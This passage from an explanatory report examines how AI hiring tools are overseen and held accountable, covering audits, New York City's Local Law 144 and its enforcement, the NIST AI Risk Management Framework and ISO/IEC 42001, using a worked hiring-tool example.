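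Many developers document their models with model cards, short reports on what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. A card might state that the hiring tool handles foreign qualifications badly. But the provider writes the card and has a commercial reason to make the tool look good. Logs are harder to embellish. They can record that a recruiter approved 40 rejections in ten minutes without opening any CVs, which is strong evidence that nobody reviewed them. Logs are less useful for showing that a review did happen, because a CV can stay open for three minutes without anyone reading it.

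An **impact assessment** asks before the purchase whom the tool could harm, how badly, and what the employer will do about it. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) build a similar step into their method for **internal audit** in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which has five stages:

1. **Scoping:** the auditors examine the intended use and its possible social impact.
2. **Mapping:** they work out who is involved and interview the people building the system.
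3. **Collecting artefacts:** they gather the documents that should exist, such as model cards, and note which are missing.
4. **Testing:** they try to make the system fail and judge how serious the failures are.
5. **Reflection:** they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree with the developers on what to fix.

The main advantage of internal auditing is that auditors can see the code and data and stop a bad tool before anyone uses it, while outside auditors usually begin after its release. But the company pays its internal auditors and decides whether to publish what they find. Raji and colleagues illustrated the method with a fictional company, so their example explains how it would work but is not evidence that it prevents harm.

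An **external audit** should be more independent, and research cited in *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) suggests that third-party audits tend to be better than internal ones. External audits vary a lot in what they examine. An auditor might test the hiring tool for discrimination, but a certification audit under ISO/IEC 42001 looks at how an organisation manages its AI, so a certificate does not mean that anyone has checked the tool's rankings.

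**Incident reports** let others learn from a failure. A rise in their number is hard to interpret because it can mean more failures or more honest reporting. **Appeal** is the only one of the eight tools that gives the applicant an answer about their own case. EU law gives some affected persons a right to an explanation, which would help them decide whether to appeal.

Appeals take the employer little time but correct few mistakes. Suppose 2% of the 9,000 low-ranked applicants appeal each month. At three minutes each, the 180 appeals take nine hours. The 270 wrongly ranked applicants cannot see the ranking, so they may be no more likely to appeal than the others. In that case, only about five of them get a second look.

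### Who has to answer under New York's Local Law 144

New York City has tried to combine several of these tools in one law. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. Violations carry penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day. Applicants can ask for an alternative process, but an employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for instance for a disabled applicant.

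The duties fall on employers because the city has little power over software firms based elsewhere. Employers must therefore answer for software that vendors hold the information about. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in the audits, and one auditor said that getting data from vendors was among the biggest obstacles to compliance.

Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The employer in this report's example could say that its recruiters give the ranking no more weight than work experience, and conclude that the tool needs no audit. The law could therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software. Groves and colleagues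 found that vendors and large employers had lobbied for the narrow definition.

Under this definition, an employer can fall outside the law's scope by having people review the tool's output, and nobody tests whether the review is real. The employer can therefore avoid an audit of the tool's rankings even if its recruiters approve nearly every one in under two minutes.

Unsurprisingly, few employers have published anything. About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, decided that theirs was exempt, or posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call **null compliance**. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación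 and colleagues, 2025) describes a later search that took hundreds of hours and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

### What the bias audits measure

The audits report an **impact ratio**, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

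Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits from 44 published reports and found that 53% of the audits had a ratio below 0.8 for at least one group. Wright and colleagues had found that nearly all the audits in their smaller sample reported ratios above 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit contains many ratios, and a single one below 0.8 is enough to place it in the 53%.

Missing data makes both results less certain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the example above had another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and their impact ratio would be 0.6. If it advanced all 50, the ratio would be about 1.27. The published ratio would be 0.9 in either case.

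Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In the unlikely worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure was 28%.

Some audits used data with little connection to real hiring. The law lets an employer use records pooled from several companies, so the audit may include few or none of the employer's own applicants. It also allows test data if there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, which would make almost any tool look fair. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave "stellar results". Another described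 a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split.

The metric can also miss disparities among the top-ranked applicants. For tools that score applicants, the audit compares how often each group scores above the median, but the employer in the example wants the top 1,000 of 10,000. If men and women were equally likely to land in the top half but men took most of the top tenth, the audit would still show a perfect ratio of 1. The audit also does not measure whether the tool ranks good applicants too low. If the 270 mistakes a month fell evenly across race and sex, they would not show up in the impact ratios.

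The law did bring into public view figures that companies had kept private, and some auditors told Groves and colleagues that it had prompted clients to document their systems and take a wider interest in responsible AI.

### Who checks, and what happens next

An employer complies with Local Law 144 by publishing its audit results, however bad they are. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require anyone to repair or stop using a biased tool. In Bovens's terms, it obliges the employer to give an account but provides for no judgement of the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a published audit could help an applicant to sue, so an employer with poor results has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt.

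The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) must check that employers carry out and publish the audits. The New York State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. All 32 companies came from researchers' and civil liberties campaigners' lists of employers that had published audits, so the review could not catch employers that had published nothing.

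The DCWP relied mainly on complaints and, according to Hoodline (2026), received only two about these tools during the period. In testimony to the City Council, the DCWP mentioned the small number of complaints and called its approach "education-first". But few complaints may just mean that complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Applicants also can't complain about a tool if they don't know it ranked them.

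Sources disagree about whether the DCWP could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no powers to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report the Comptroller's finding that the DCWP may enforce the law proactively but rarely does. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. Even without special powers, the DCWP can read what employers publish on their websites.

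The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better and review bias audits more thoroughly, but declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported. Those two refusals matter most because better complaint handling helps little if almost nobody complains.

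Enforcement may be about to get stricter. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote in 2025. Since then, the city has given the DCWP more money and staff, and the department's new commissioner has made algorithmic decision-making one of his priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Stricter enforcement could lead to more audits and make them more accurate, but the law would still set no limit on how much bias a tool may show.

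From October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to tell applicants when such a tool substantially influences a decision, what data it uses and where the data comes from, but they will not have to commission bias audits. However, the Washington Legal Foundation notes that courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims. That would give employers a reason to test their own use of the tool, since they may have to defend those tests in court.

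## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) offers organisations a way to decide what to test, who should test it and what to write down. An employer could use it, for example, if it may have to defend its use of a hiring tool. The framework is meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI, in any sector. The US Congress directed NIST to develop it in a 2020 law, and NIST drew on three public workshops and on comments on two drafts.

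### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out 72 desired outcomes, called subcategories, under four functions:

- **Govern** covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture. The employer decides who may buy AI tools, who answers for them and how much risk it will accept.
- **Map** establishes the context. The employer works out what the tool is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, then makes a first decision about whether to go ahead.
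- **Measure** covers testing and tracking. The employer has recruiters check a random 500 low-ranked applications for good applicants.
- **Manage** covers the response. The employer deals with the most serious problems first, and may fix the tool, accept some of the risk or stop using it.

The Govern function applies throughout. The other three functions correspond roughly to the five-step cycle described earlier, although organisations may carry them out in any order and should repeat them.

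A companion Playbook suggests actions for each outcome. Its *Map* chapter recommends considering alternatives that don't use AI and setting a level of risk above which the organisation won't deploy the system. The decision to go ahead should also be independent of anyone's financial or reputational interests, so a head of recruitment who has already promised savings from the hiring tool should not make that decision alone. The organisation may also reject a system because its risks are too hard to map.

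Measuring a system that replaces human work also requires a human baseline. The hiring tool ranks 270 good applicants too low each month, which is an improvement only if recruiters working without it would wrongly reject more than that. NIST acknowledges that such baselines are hard to establish because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

Risk in the framework includes harm to individuals, communities and the environment as well as to organisations. If a hiring system denies a good applicant an interview, that harm counts even if the employer loses nothing. But under Manage 1.4, organisations document the residual risks to those who acquire the system and to its end users, which leaves out rejected applicants.

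### Trustworthiness in place of trust

NIST gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

1. valid and reliable
2. safe
3. secure and resilient
4. accountable and transparent
5. explainable and interpretable
6. privacy-enhanced
7. fair, with harmful bias managed

Validity and reliability are the foundation for the other characteristics, since a hiring tool that cannot identify good applicants is useless even if it is private and secure. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics. Explainability concerns how a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means in context. A recruiter might know that the tool compares CVs with past hires (explainability) without knowing whether a low score means "unqualified" or just "unusual" (interpretability).

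The characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. Analysis can show how large such a trade-off is, but not how to resolve it. NIST leaves that decision to the organisation, which should be able to justify its choice openly.

All seven describe the system and the organisation behind it. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier NIST draft by Brian Stanton and Theodore Jensen from 2021, starts from the user instead. It models trust as depending on the person, including their general readiness to trust, and on how trustworthy the system seems to them in a particular setting. Its formula covers nine characteristics, including accuracy, security and privacy. It weights each by how much it matters for the task, and considers whether the system seems good enough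 at it given the risk. Accuracy of 90% may be acceptable in a music service, because a listener can skip a bad song, but may be too low for diagnosing cancer.

Under this model, a recruiter and an applicant could reasonably trust the same hiring tool to different degrees, because the applicant has more to lose. Because the model describes perceptions, which may be wrong, it is useful for studying why people rely on a system but is a poor basis for certifying one.

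The 2023 framework mostly treats trust as a result of trustworthiness. NIST writes that managing risks well will make systems more trustworthy and so "cultivate public trust". This step is doubtful, because people can trust a bad tool with a polished interface and distrust a good one. NIST also writes that transparency increases confidence in a system by helping people understand it. But calibrated trust requires that transparency also reduce people's confidence when the system is bad.

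NIST recognises overtrust, warning that people may assume AI works well in all settings and that they often see it, rightly or wrongly, as more objective than humans. But none of the framework's 72 subcategories mentions how much users trust or rely on a system.

### What "voluntary" means in practice

NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, even for an organisation that adopts every subcategory. One employer might set its limit at 300 good applicants wrongly ranked low each month, and another at 100. If each uses a tool that makes 270 such mistakes a month, the first can keep using it and the second has to act, but both can correctly claim to follow the framework.

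Under the framework, organisations should comply with existing laws and industry rules on risk, and set "reasonable" limits of their own where there are none. They should also stop developing or using a system when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. But NIST does not check whether the limits are reasonable or whether organisations stop. It acknowledges that using the framework alone will not create the right incentives, which depend on commitment from senior management.

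Organisations can still face outside pressure to follow the framework. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a separate NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. The risk management framework could become one too, since a court deciding whether an employer was careful needs a standard against which to compare the employer's conduct.

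Other authorities can also examine similar practices directly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. OCC (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", a change in terminology explained below. The framework includes controls that put people in the loop or on the loop. Banks must undergo these examinations, whereas employers' use of the Playbook is voluntary.

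### Applying the subcategories to the hiring tool

Organisations can adapt the framework to a particular use by writing a **profile**, which may compare their current practice with their target. NIST gives hiring as an example of such a use. The table sketches part of a profile for the hiring tool, using the ten subcategories that most directly concern oversight and accountability.

| Subcategory | Desired outcome | What the employer could do |
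|---|---|---|
| **Govern 2.1** | Staff know their roles in managing AI risks and whom to tell about them | Name who checks rankings, who investigates complaints and who contacts the provider |
| **Govern 2.3** | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risks | Have an executive approve the limit on wrongly low-ranked applicants |
| **Govern 3.2** | Policies distinguish the roles of people who work with AI and people who oversee it | Separate the recruiter who uses the ranking from the analyst who tracks its errors |
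| **Map 2.2** | Documents describe the system's limits and how people may use and oversee its output | Record that the tool handles career gaps and foreign qualifications badly |
| **Map 3.4** | The organisation defines and assesses how operators become proficient | Train and test recruiters on old applications with known ranking errors |
| **Map 3.5** | The organisation defines, assesses and documents its oversight processes | Set a maximum workload and check how many errors recruiters catch |
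| **Measure 2.8** | The organisation examines risks to transparency and accountability | Ask whether it could explain a rejection in court if the provider keeps the model secret |
| **Measure 3.3** | Users and affected communities can report problems and appeal, and evaluations use the results | Tell applicants about the ranking, offer a second reading and count successful appeals |
| **Manage 2.4** | Named people can override or switch off a system that does not work as intended | Decide who can switch the tool off and at what error rate |
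| **Manage 4.1** | Monitoring after deployment covers feedback, appeals, overrides, incidents and changes | Repeat the 500-application sample after each software update |

The right-hand column is more demanding than the framework. An employer could meet a minimal reading of Map 3.5 with a document stating that two recruiters review every ranking, even if the recruiters have less than two minutes per application. The Playbook's *Govern* chapter suggests eight actions for Govern 3.2, all of them about establishing policies, procedures or training protocols. They include proficiency standards for overseers, which would help, but no test of whether overseers catch errors.

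The framework can also be read more strictly, as supporting but not requiring measurement of how well human oversight works. Map 3.5 includes assessing oversight processes, and under Measure 1.2 organisations regularly assess the effectiveness of their existing controls, which include human oversight. An employer that plants errors among its applications and finds that recruiters miss half of them is doing what Measure 1.2 describes. NIST also includes "human-AI configurations" among the things to track with metrics, so the employer could add the two ratios of appropriate reliance.

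On accountability, the Playbook recommends keeping the people who test a system separate from those who develop it, and giving staff a way to escalate concerns. Organisations can also document who is ultimately responsible for an AI system's decisions, and whether that person knows the system's intended uses and limitations. This is close to the tracing condition for meaningful human control, and an organisation that documented it could find out whether anyone met that condition.

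Govern 2.3 places responsibility with executives, which makes it harder to turn a recruiter into a moral crumple zone. The Playbook adds that management can give people at each level the power and resources to manage risk. But in Bovens's terms, most of this accountability has no outside forum. Recruiters answer to managers and managers to executives, and the framework creates no body that can question the executives or impose consequences on them. The framework's discussion of accountability defines transparency but not accountability itself, and notes that the relationship between accountability and risk varies between cultures and legal systems.

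Measure 3.3 gives applicants a way to appeal the tool's decisions, but appeals can mislead an employer that uses them to estimate how often the tool is wrong. If 180 low-ranked applicants appeal and five of them deserved an interview, the tool seems to be wrong about 3% of the time. That matches its true error rate only if the people who appeal resemble those who don't. Confident applicants may be more likely to appeal, whatever their ability, so the employer still needs its random sample.

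Manage 2.4 is also hard to achieve, even though the employer can easily name someone who may switch the hiring tool off. The two recruiters do not have time to read every application without the tool, and a manager who knows that thousands would go unread will hesitate to switch it off. To make switching it off practical, the employer would need a fallback, such as temporary staff or a simple eligibility check to reduce the number of applications.

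### What Appendix C leaves open

NIST discusses human-AI interaction most fully in Appendix C, which is only two pages long. It presents four issues that need further thought and research.

Organisations need to define who makes decisions and who oversees the AI system. The system may decide alone, pass decisions to an expert or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. NIST accepts that some systems need no human oversight, such as a model that improves video compression.

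Bias can enter an AI system during both development and use. Designers, managers and users all bring their own assumptions to it, and an organisation's habits affect who controls decisions. For example, a hiring tool can be biased by what its designers counted as a successful career, before a recruiter sees a ranking.

Results vary when people work with AI. In some conditions, such as tasks that rely on perceptual judgement, AI can amplify people's biases, so that the two together make more biased decisions than either would alone. In other conditions, they do better together. The later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues supports the view that results vary, but gives a reason for caution about expecting improvement, since people with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

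**Presenting information.** People interpret outputs and explanations differently depending on their preferences and skills, so an explanation that helps one recruiter may mislead another.

NIST ends the appendix by calling for more study of how far organisations empower and incentivise people to challenge AI output. It also suggests collecting data on how often and why people overrule deployed systems.

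Later research has partly answered the first question. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and cases such as Robodebt show how targets can discourage people from using a power they formally have. The second suggestion would help only if organisations also recorded how often the system was wrong.

Appendix C, the framework's main discussion of people, omits the most relevant findings of human factors research. It does not mention automation bias or reliance by name, although researchers had studied both for decades. Part of that literature appears in the Playbook's references, which for Govern 3.2 include Elish on moral crumple zones, the National Academies' report on human-AI teaming and Green's critique of oversight policies. The suggested actions do not adopt Green's central proposal that organisations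 should provide evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

### "Human-AI configuration" and generative AI

NIST uses the term "human-AI configuration" in more than one sense. In Appendix C, configurations range from fully manual to fully autonomous, so every AI system has one. In the Playbook's suggestions for Govern 3.2, NIST describes them as arrangements in which people explicitly treat an AI system as a member of a mostly human team. The hiring tool has a configuration in the first sense but probably not in the second, because the recruiters treat it as a ranking tool. An employer that read only the Playbook might conclude that these suggestions did not apply to it. In using the second sense, NIST also adopts the language of AI as a teammate, which Shneiderman rejects.

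In July 2024 NIST published a Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists human-AI configuration as one of twelve risks. Here the term covers people treating these systems as human, becoming emotionally attached to them, relying on them too much or being unreasonably averse to them.

The profile is much closer to the research on trust than the original framework was. It covers both automation bias and the opposite mistake, undue distrust of a system's output. For example, if the hiring tool used a language model to write a paragraph about each applicant, some recruiters might accept a bad ranking because the paragraph was well written, while others might ignore every paragraph because a machine wrote it. An employer could use the profile as a reason to test for both mistakes.

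The profile's suggested actions focus more narrowly on governance, content provenance (tracing where content comes from), testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. Testing before deployment can show whether recruiters follow bad advice in a trial, but not whether they still check the advice after a year. NIST produced the profile under an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST's main web page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still lists the profile.

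### The National Academies' workshops

NIST also paid for advice on the questions that Appendix C left open. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records four workshop sessions from June and July 2024. Shneiderman and Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia chaired the planning committee, and Elish was a member. The committee's task was to find approaches that NIST could include in more detailed guidance building on the framework. The sessions covered who should take part in designing AI, how to evaluate and oversee it, and how an organisation's culture affects safety.

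At the session on evaluation, summarised in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that users need guidance and training on when to override an AI system, and suggested advisory councils drawn from affected groups. She also discussed New York's bias audits, which do not cover disability. Advocates who asked why were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

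Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind warned against this way of choosing what to measure. She wanted evaluators to set priorities by the effect on vulnerable people and large groups, and to test how people interact with a system as well as the model alone. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University argued that people who know the field should help define success before anyone builds the tool. Recruiters, for example, could then object if the provider planned to define a good applicant as someone who resembled past hires.

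Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University pointed out that a good prediction does not always lead to a good decision, and called for randomised trials lasting years. An employer could use the tool to fill some posts, chosen at random, fill the rest without it, and compare how the new staff perform. The comparison would provide strong evidence, but few employers hire enough people for similar jobs for such a trial to work. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University noted that cost already limits what evaluators do.

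The panel also disagreed about trustworthiness, the framework's central term. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said that some researchers had stopped measuring it because they found more specific properties useful or believed that no universal notion of it exists. Weidinger replied that people were still measuring it but now called it safety. NIST divides trustworthiness into seven characteristics and expects organisations to choose measures that suit the context, which partly answers Wallach's point. But this flexibility also makes it hard to compare systems that different organisations call trustworthy.

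These were individual speakers' views, and the National Academies did not endorse them as recommendations. NIST's main page for the framework lists a playbook, a roadmap, the Generative AI Profile and an April 2026 concept note on critical infrastructure, but no guide to human and organisational factors.

### The revision and the change to "super intelligence"

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In August 2026, the website carrying NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) still described the revision as in progress. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after revising the framework.

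The instruction does not mention trust, oversight or accountability, but it could affect them because of how the framework is organised. Govern 3.2, on roles in human oversight, belongs to a category that begins "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". NIST will presumably have to rewrite or remove that heading, but it could keep Govern 3.2 unchanged under a new one, and the instruction gives no reason to drop it. The numbering may still change, so an employer that cites subcategories in its policies or contracts should record which version it means.

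The revision could also reduce attention to the people AI systems affect. The current framework recommends demographically diverse teams partly because they may notice risks that others miss. An employer whose team included someone with a long career gap might have asked earlier how the hiring tool treats applicants with such gaps. NIST could preserve this benefit without using the terms it has to remove if it asked for teams with a range of experience and for consultation with applicants.

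The vocabulary has also changed. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", without changing its legal definition. In these documents the term therefore includes ordinary systems such as the hiring tool, whereas researchers usually reserve it for AI that far exceeds human abilities.

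So far the order has affected NIST's new publications more than the framework. NIST's *Super intelligence*, a topic page from 2017 that was updated the day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. But *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), an October NIST bulletin about managing technology risks, lists "super intelligence" alongside cybersecurity and privacy.

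NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026) announces a report on a May workshop where more than 400 participants discussed how to handle attacks on AI systems and harms from their misuse or malfunction. Areas for future work include clarifying how model developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility when something goes wrong.

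## ISO/IEC standards for AI management and risk

NIST does not check whether employers that claim to follow its framework actually do. An employer that wants an outside check can turn to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write AI standards through a joint committee. The main one, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) has the same text. The European standards body CEN approved the standard unchanged in March 2026, but that approval alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

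### How a management-system standard works

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes with which an organisation runs some part of its work. Many companies already use ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability in applications built on language models, explains that ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with ISO/IEC 27001, so a company can easily combine the two. Both the hiring tool's provider and the employer could adopt it. The employer would go through six steps:

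1. **Scope and policy.** The employer decides which parts of the business the system covers, and top management issues an AI policy.
2. **Risk assessment.** It sets criteria for acceptable risk, then assesses how likely each risk is and what the consequences would be for the organisation, individuals and society.
3. **Controls.** It works out which controls it needs and compares them with a reference list of 38 in Annex A, in case it has overlooked any.
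4. **Statement of applicability.** It lists the necessary controls and justifies what it included and excluded. An employer that buys its tool might exclude the control on preparing training data, because only the provider does that.
5. **Residual risk.** A designated manager approves the plan and accepts the risk that remains.
6. **Checking.** The employer monitors its controls, audits itself, reports the results to top management and corrects what went wrong.

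An auditor from a certification body then examines the system and decides whether it meets the requirements. Certification bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which dates from 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. The joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), also registered preliminary work on guidelines for auditing these systems. Such guidelines could help auditors, because ISO/IEC 42001 leaves so much to the organisation that two auditors might reasonably disagree about the same employer.

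The ISO/IEC standards define risk more broadly than safety engineering does, as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. Organisations look for risks that help or hinder their own AI objectives, so an employer whose only AI objective was to fill posts quickly might overlook the effects on rejected applicants. However, the employer must also carry out a separate impact assessment covering individuals and society, and consider the results when it assesses risk. Its records should therefore include the applicants' lost interviews, though it decides how much weight to give them.

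### Requirements, controls and guidance

The six steps are requirements, so an employer that skips one does not conform to the standard. The controls in Annex A are more flexible. An employer can design its own controls, and can leave out any in the annex if it justifies the exclusion. Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control, which the employer has to consider but can depart from without recording why.

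The table shows what this means for the controls closest to trust, oversight and accountability.

| Annex A control | What the employer must do if it selects the control | What Annex B only recommends or suggests |
|---|---|---|
| **Roles** (A.3.2) | Define and allocate roles for AI | Consider human oversight, one of 12 areas that may need a role |
| **Reporting of concerns** (A.3.3) | Set up a process for reporting concerns about its role with an AI system | Allow confidential or anonymous reports, protect people from reprisals and give investigators real powers |
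| **Impact on individuals** (A.5.4) | Assess and document possible impacts throughout the system's life | Consider fairness, accountability, human rights and the needs of groups such as workers |
| **Event logs** (A.6.2.8) | Decide when to keep logs, at least while the system is in use | Log times of use, input data and outputs outside the intended range |
| **Information for users** (A.8.2) | Work out what users need to know and provide it | Explain how accurate the system is, and how and when to override it |
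| **External reporting** (A.8.3) | Give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts | Cover problems such as unfairness |
| **Responsible use** (A.9.2, A.9.3) | Document processes and objectives for responsible use | Have trained reviewers check outputs, with authority to override them |
| **Shared responsibilities** (A.10.2) | Allocate responsibilities among itself, suppliers, customers and others | Document every party involved and its role |

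The term "human oversight" appears only in the guidance, under seven of the 38 controls, so an auditor cannot fail an employer just because nobody oversees its hiring tool. But if the employer decides that oversight is a necessary control, as it probably would for a tool that makes 270 serious mistakes a month, it must implement that control and monitor whether it works.

### How the three concepts fare

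ISO/IEC 42001 covers trustworthiness much more fully than trust. It treats security, safety, fairness, transparency and data quality as matters of trustworthiness, but contains no requirement about how far users trust or rely on a system. It does not mention automation bias. The closest concept is "technology complacency", which an informative annex lists as a possible source of risk with mature technology.

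The guidance on testing is more useful. It recommends evaluating whether people who use a system's outputs to make decisions, and people subject to those decisions, can interpret the outputs adequately. The provider could test whether recruiters and applicants understand what a score of 40 means. This would address part of an overseer's epistemic access, although a recruiter who understands a score can still defer to it when it is wrong. The guidance cites ISO 9241-210, the standard on human-centred design, only as a source of further information, so an organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without involving users in design.

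The standard's firmest requirement on oversight is that an organisation must ensure that people whose work affects its AI performance are competent through education, training or experience, and keep evidence of this. This presumably covers recruiters who check rankings, but a training certificate would normally be acceptable evidence, even if the recruiter has never had to find a bad ranking. The employer must also provide the resources the management system needs, but no clause sets a workload for overseers. Of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, the standard covers power and knowledge, mostly in guidance, and barely touches on self-control and intentions.

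Accountability under the standard is mainly internal, as in NIST's framework. The stated aim of the controls on roles and reporting is to establish accountability "within the organization". Certification adds an outside auditor who can question the employer and refuse a certificate. This makes the auditor a forum in Bovens's sense, although the employer hires the auditor. Applicants get much less, since they can report an adverse impact if the employer adopts the control for such reports, but the standard gives them no right to a second decision.

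The suggested contents of event logs have a similar gap. The examples all concern the AI system, such as when someone used it and which outputs were abnormal, and not what the overseer did. An employer that logged only these items would have no record of whether a recruiter opened a CV or overrode a ranking, so it could not use the logs to detect rubber-stamping.

### Guidance on risk and impact assessment

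ISO/IEC 42001 gives little advice on how to assess risks. Its notes refer readers to ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk management. ISO/IEC 23894 helps organisations decide how much risk to accept and describes objectives and sources of risk in more detail. It also explains how to analyse impacts on the organisation, individuals and society within one process. In hiring, for example, the same assessment would cover both lawsuits against the employer and interviews lost by applicants.

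ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, does the same for impact assessments. It covers when to carry one out, how to document it and how to fit it into risk management. Both documents are guidance, so an auditor checking an employer against ISO/IEC 42001 cannot require the employer to follow either.

It is uncertain whether a standard method leads to better assessments. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) cite a review of 38 methods that varied widely in topic, focus and format, and note that designers rarely publish evaluations of their templates. They then designed a template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. Thirteen people compared a finished report with one in a more typical format and found the new report more complete.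 The study did not test whether more complete reports lead to safer systems.

Bogucka and colleagues also describe research in which students played organisational roles and used different templates. The template affected which risks they noticed and whom they considered responsible. A shared template could therefore remind thousands of employers of a risk such as career gaps, or lead them all to miss it.

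### Controllability and trustworthiness

Two technical specifications define terms that the other documents use. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, covers what someone needs to take control of a system. This includes observing the system's state, moving it to another state and transferring control, as well as the cost of the transfer and how to handle uncertainty during it.

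Suppose a manager switches off the hiring tool halfway through a batch. Someone has to know which rejections have already gone out (the state), pass the remaining applications to recruiters (the transfer) and find the hours to read them (the cost). The status of some applicants may be unclear (the uncertainty).

However, controllability is a property of the system and does not guarantee that a person will use that control well. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, cite a definition that requires "a human or another external agent" to be able to intervene. By that definition, a tool that only another program could stop would still be controllable. They also cite a technical definition of accountability, which requires that an entity's actions be uniquely traceable to it. A log showing which recruiter clicked "reject"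 would meet this definition, even if nobody could ask the recruiter or the employer for an explanation.

The other specification, TS 5723 (2022), concerns trustworthiness. Drawing on it, Raza and colleagues describe trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Which characteristics matter depends on the system, its data and its context. The emphasis on verification fits the idea of warranted trust because it rules out trust based only on a polished interface. Expectations are a weaker basis for trustworthiness. In hiring, an employer may expect a quick shortlist while applicants expect a careful reading, and one tool can hardly provide both. People who have come to expect little from hiring software would also be easier to satisfy, even if the software were no better.

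### The unfinished standard on human oversight

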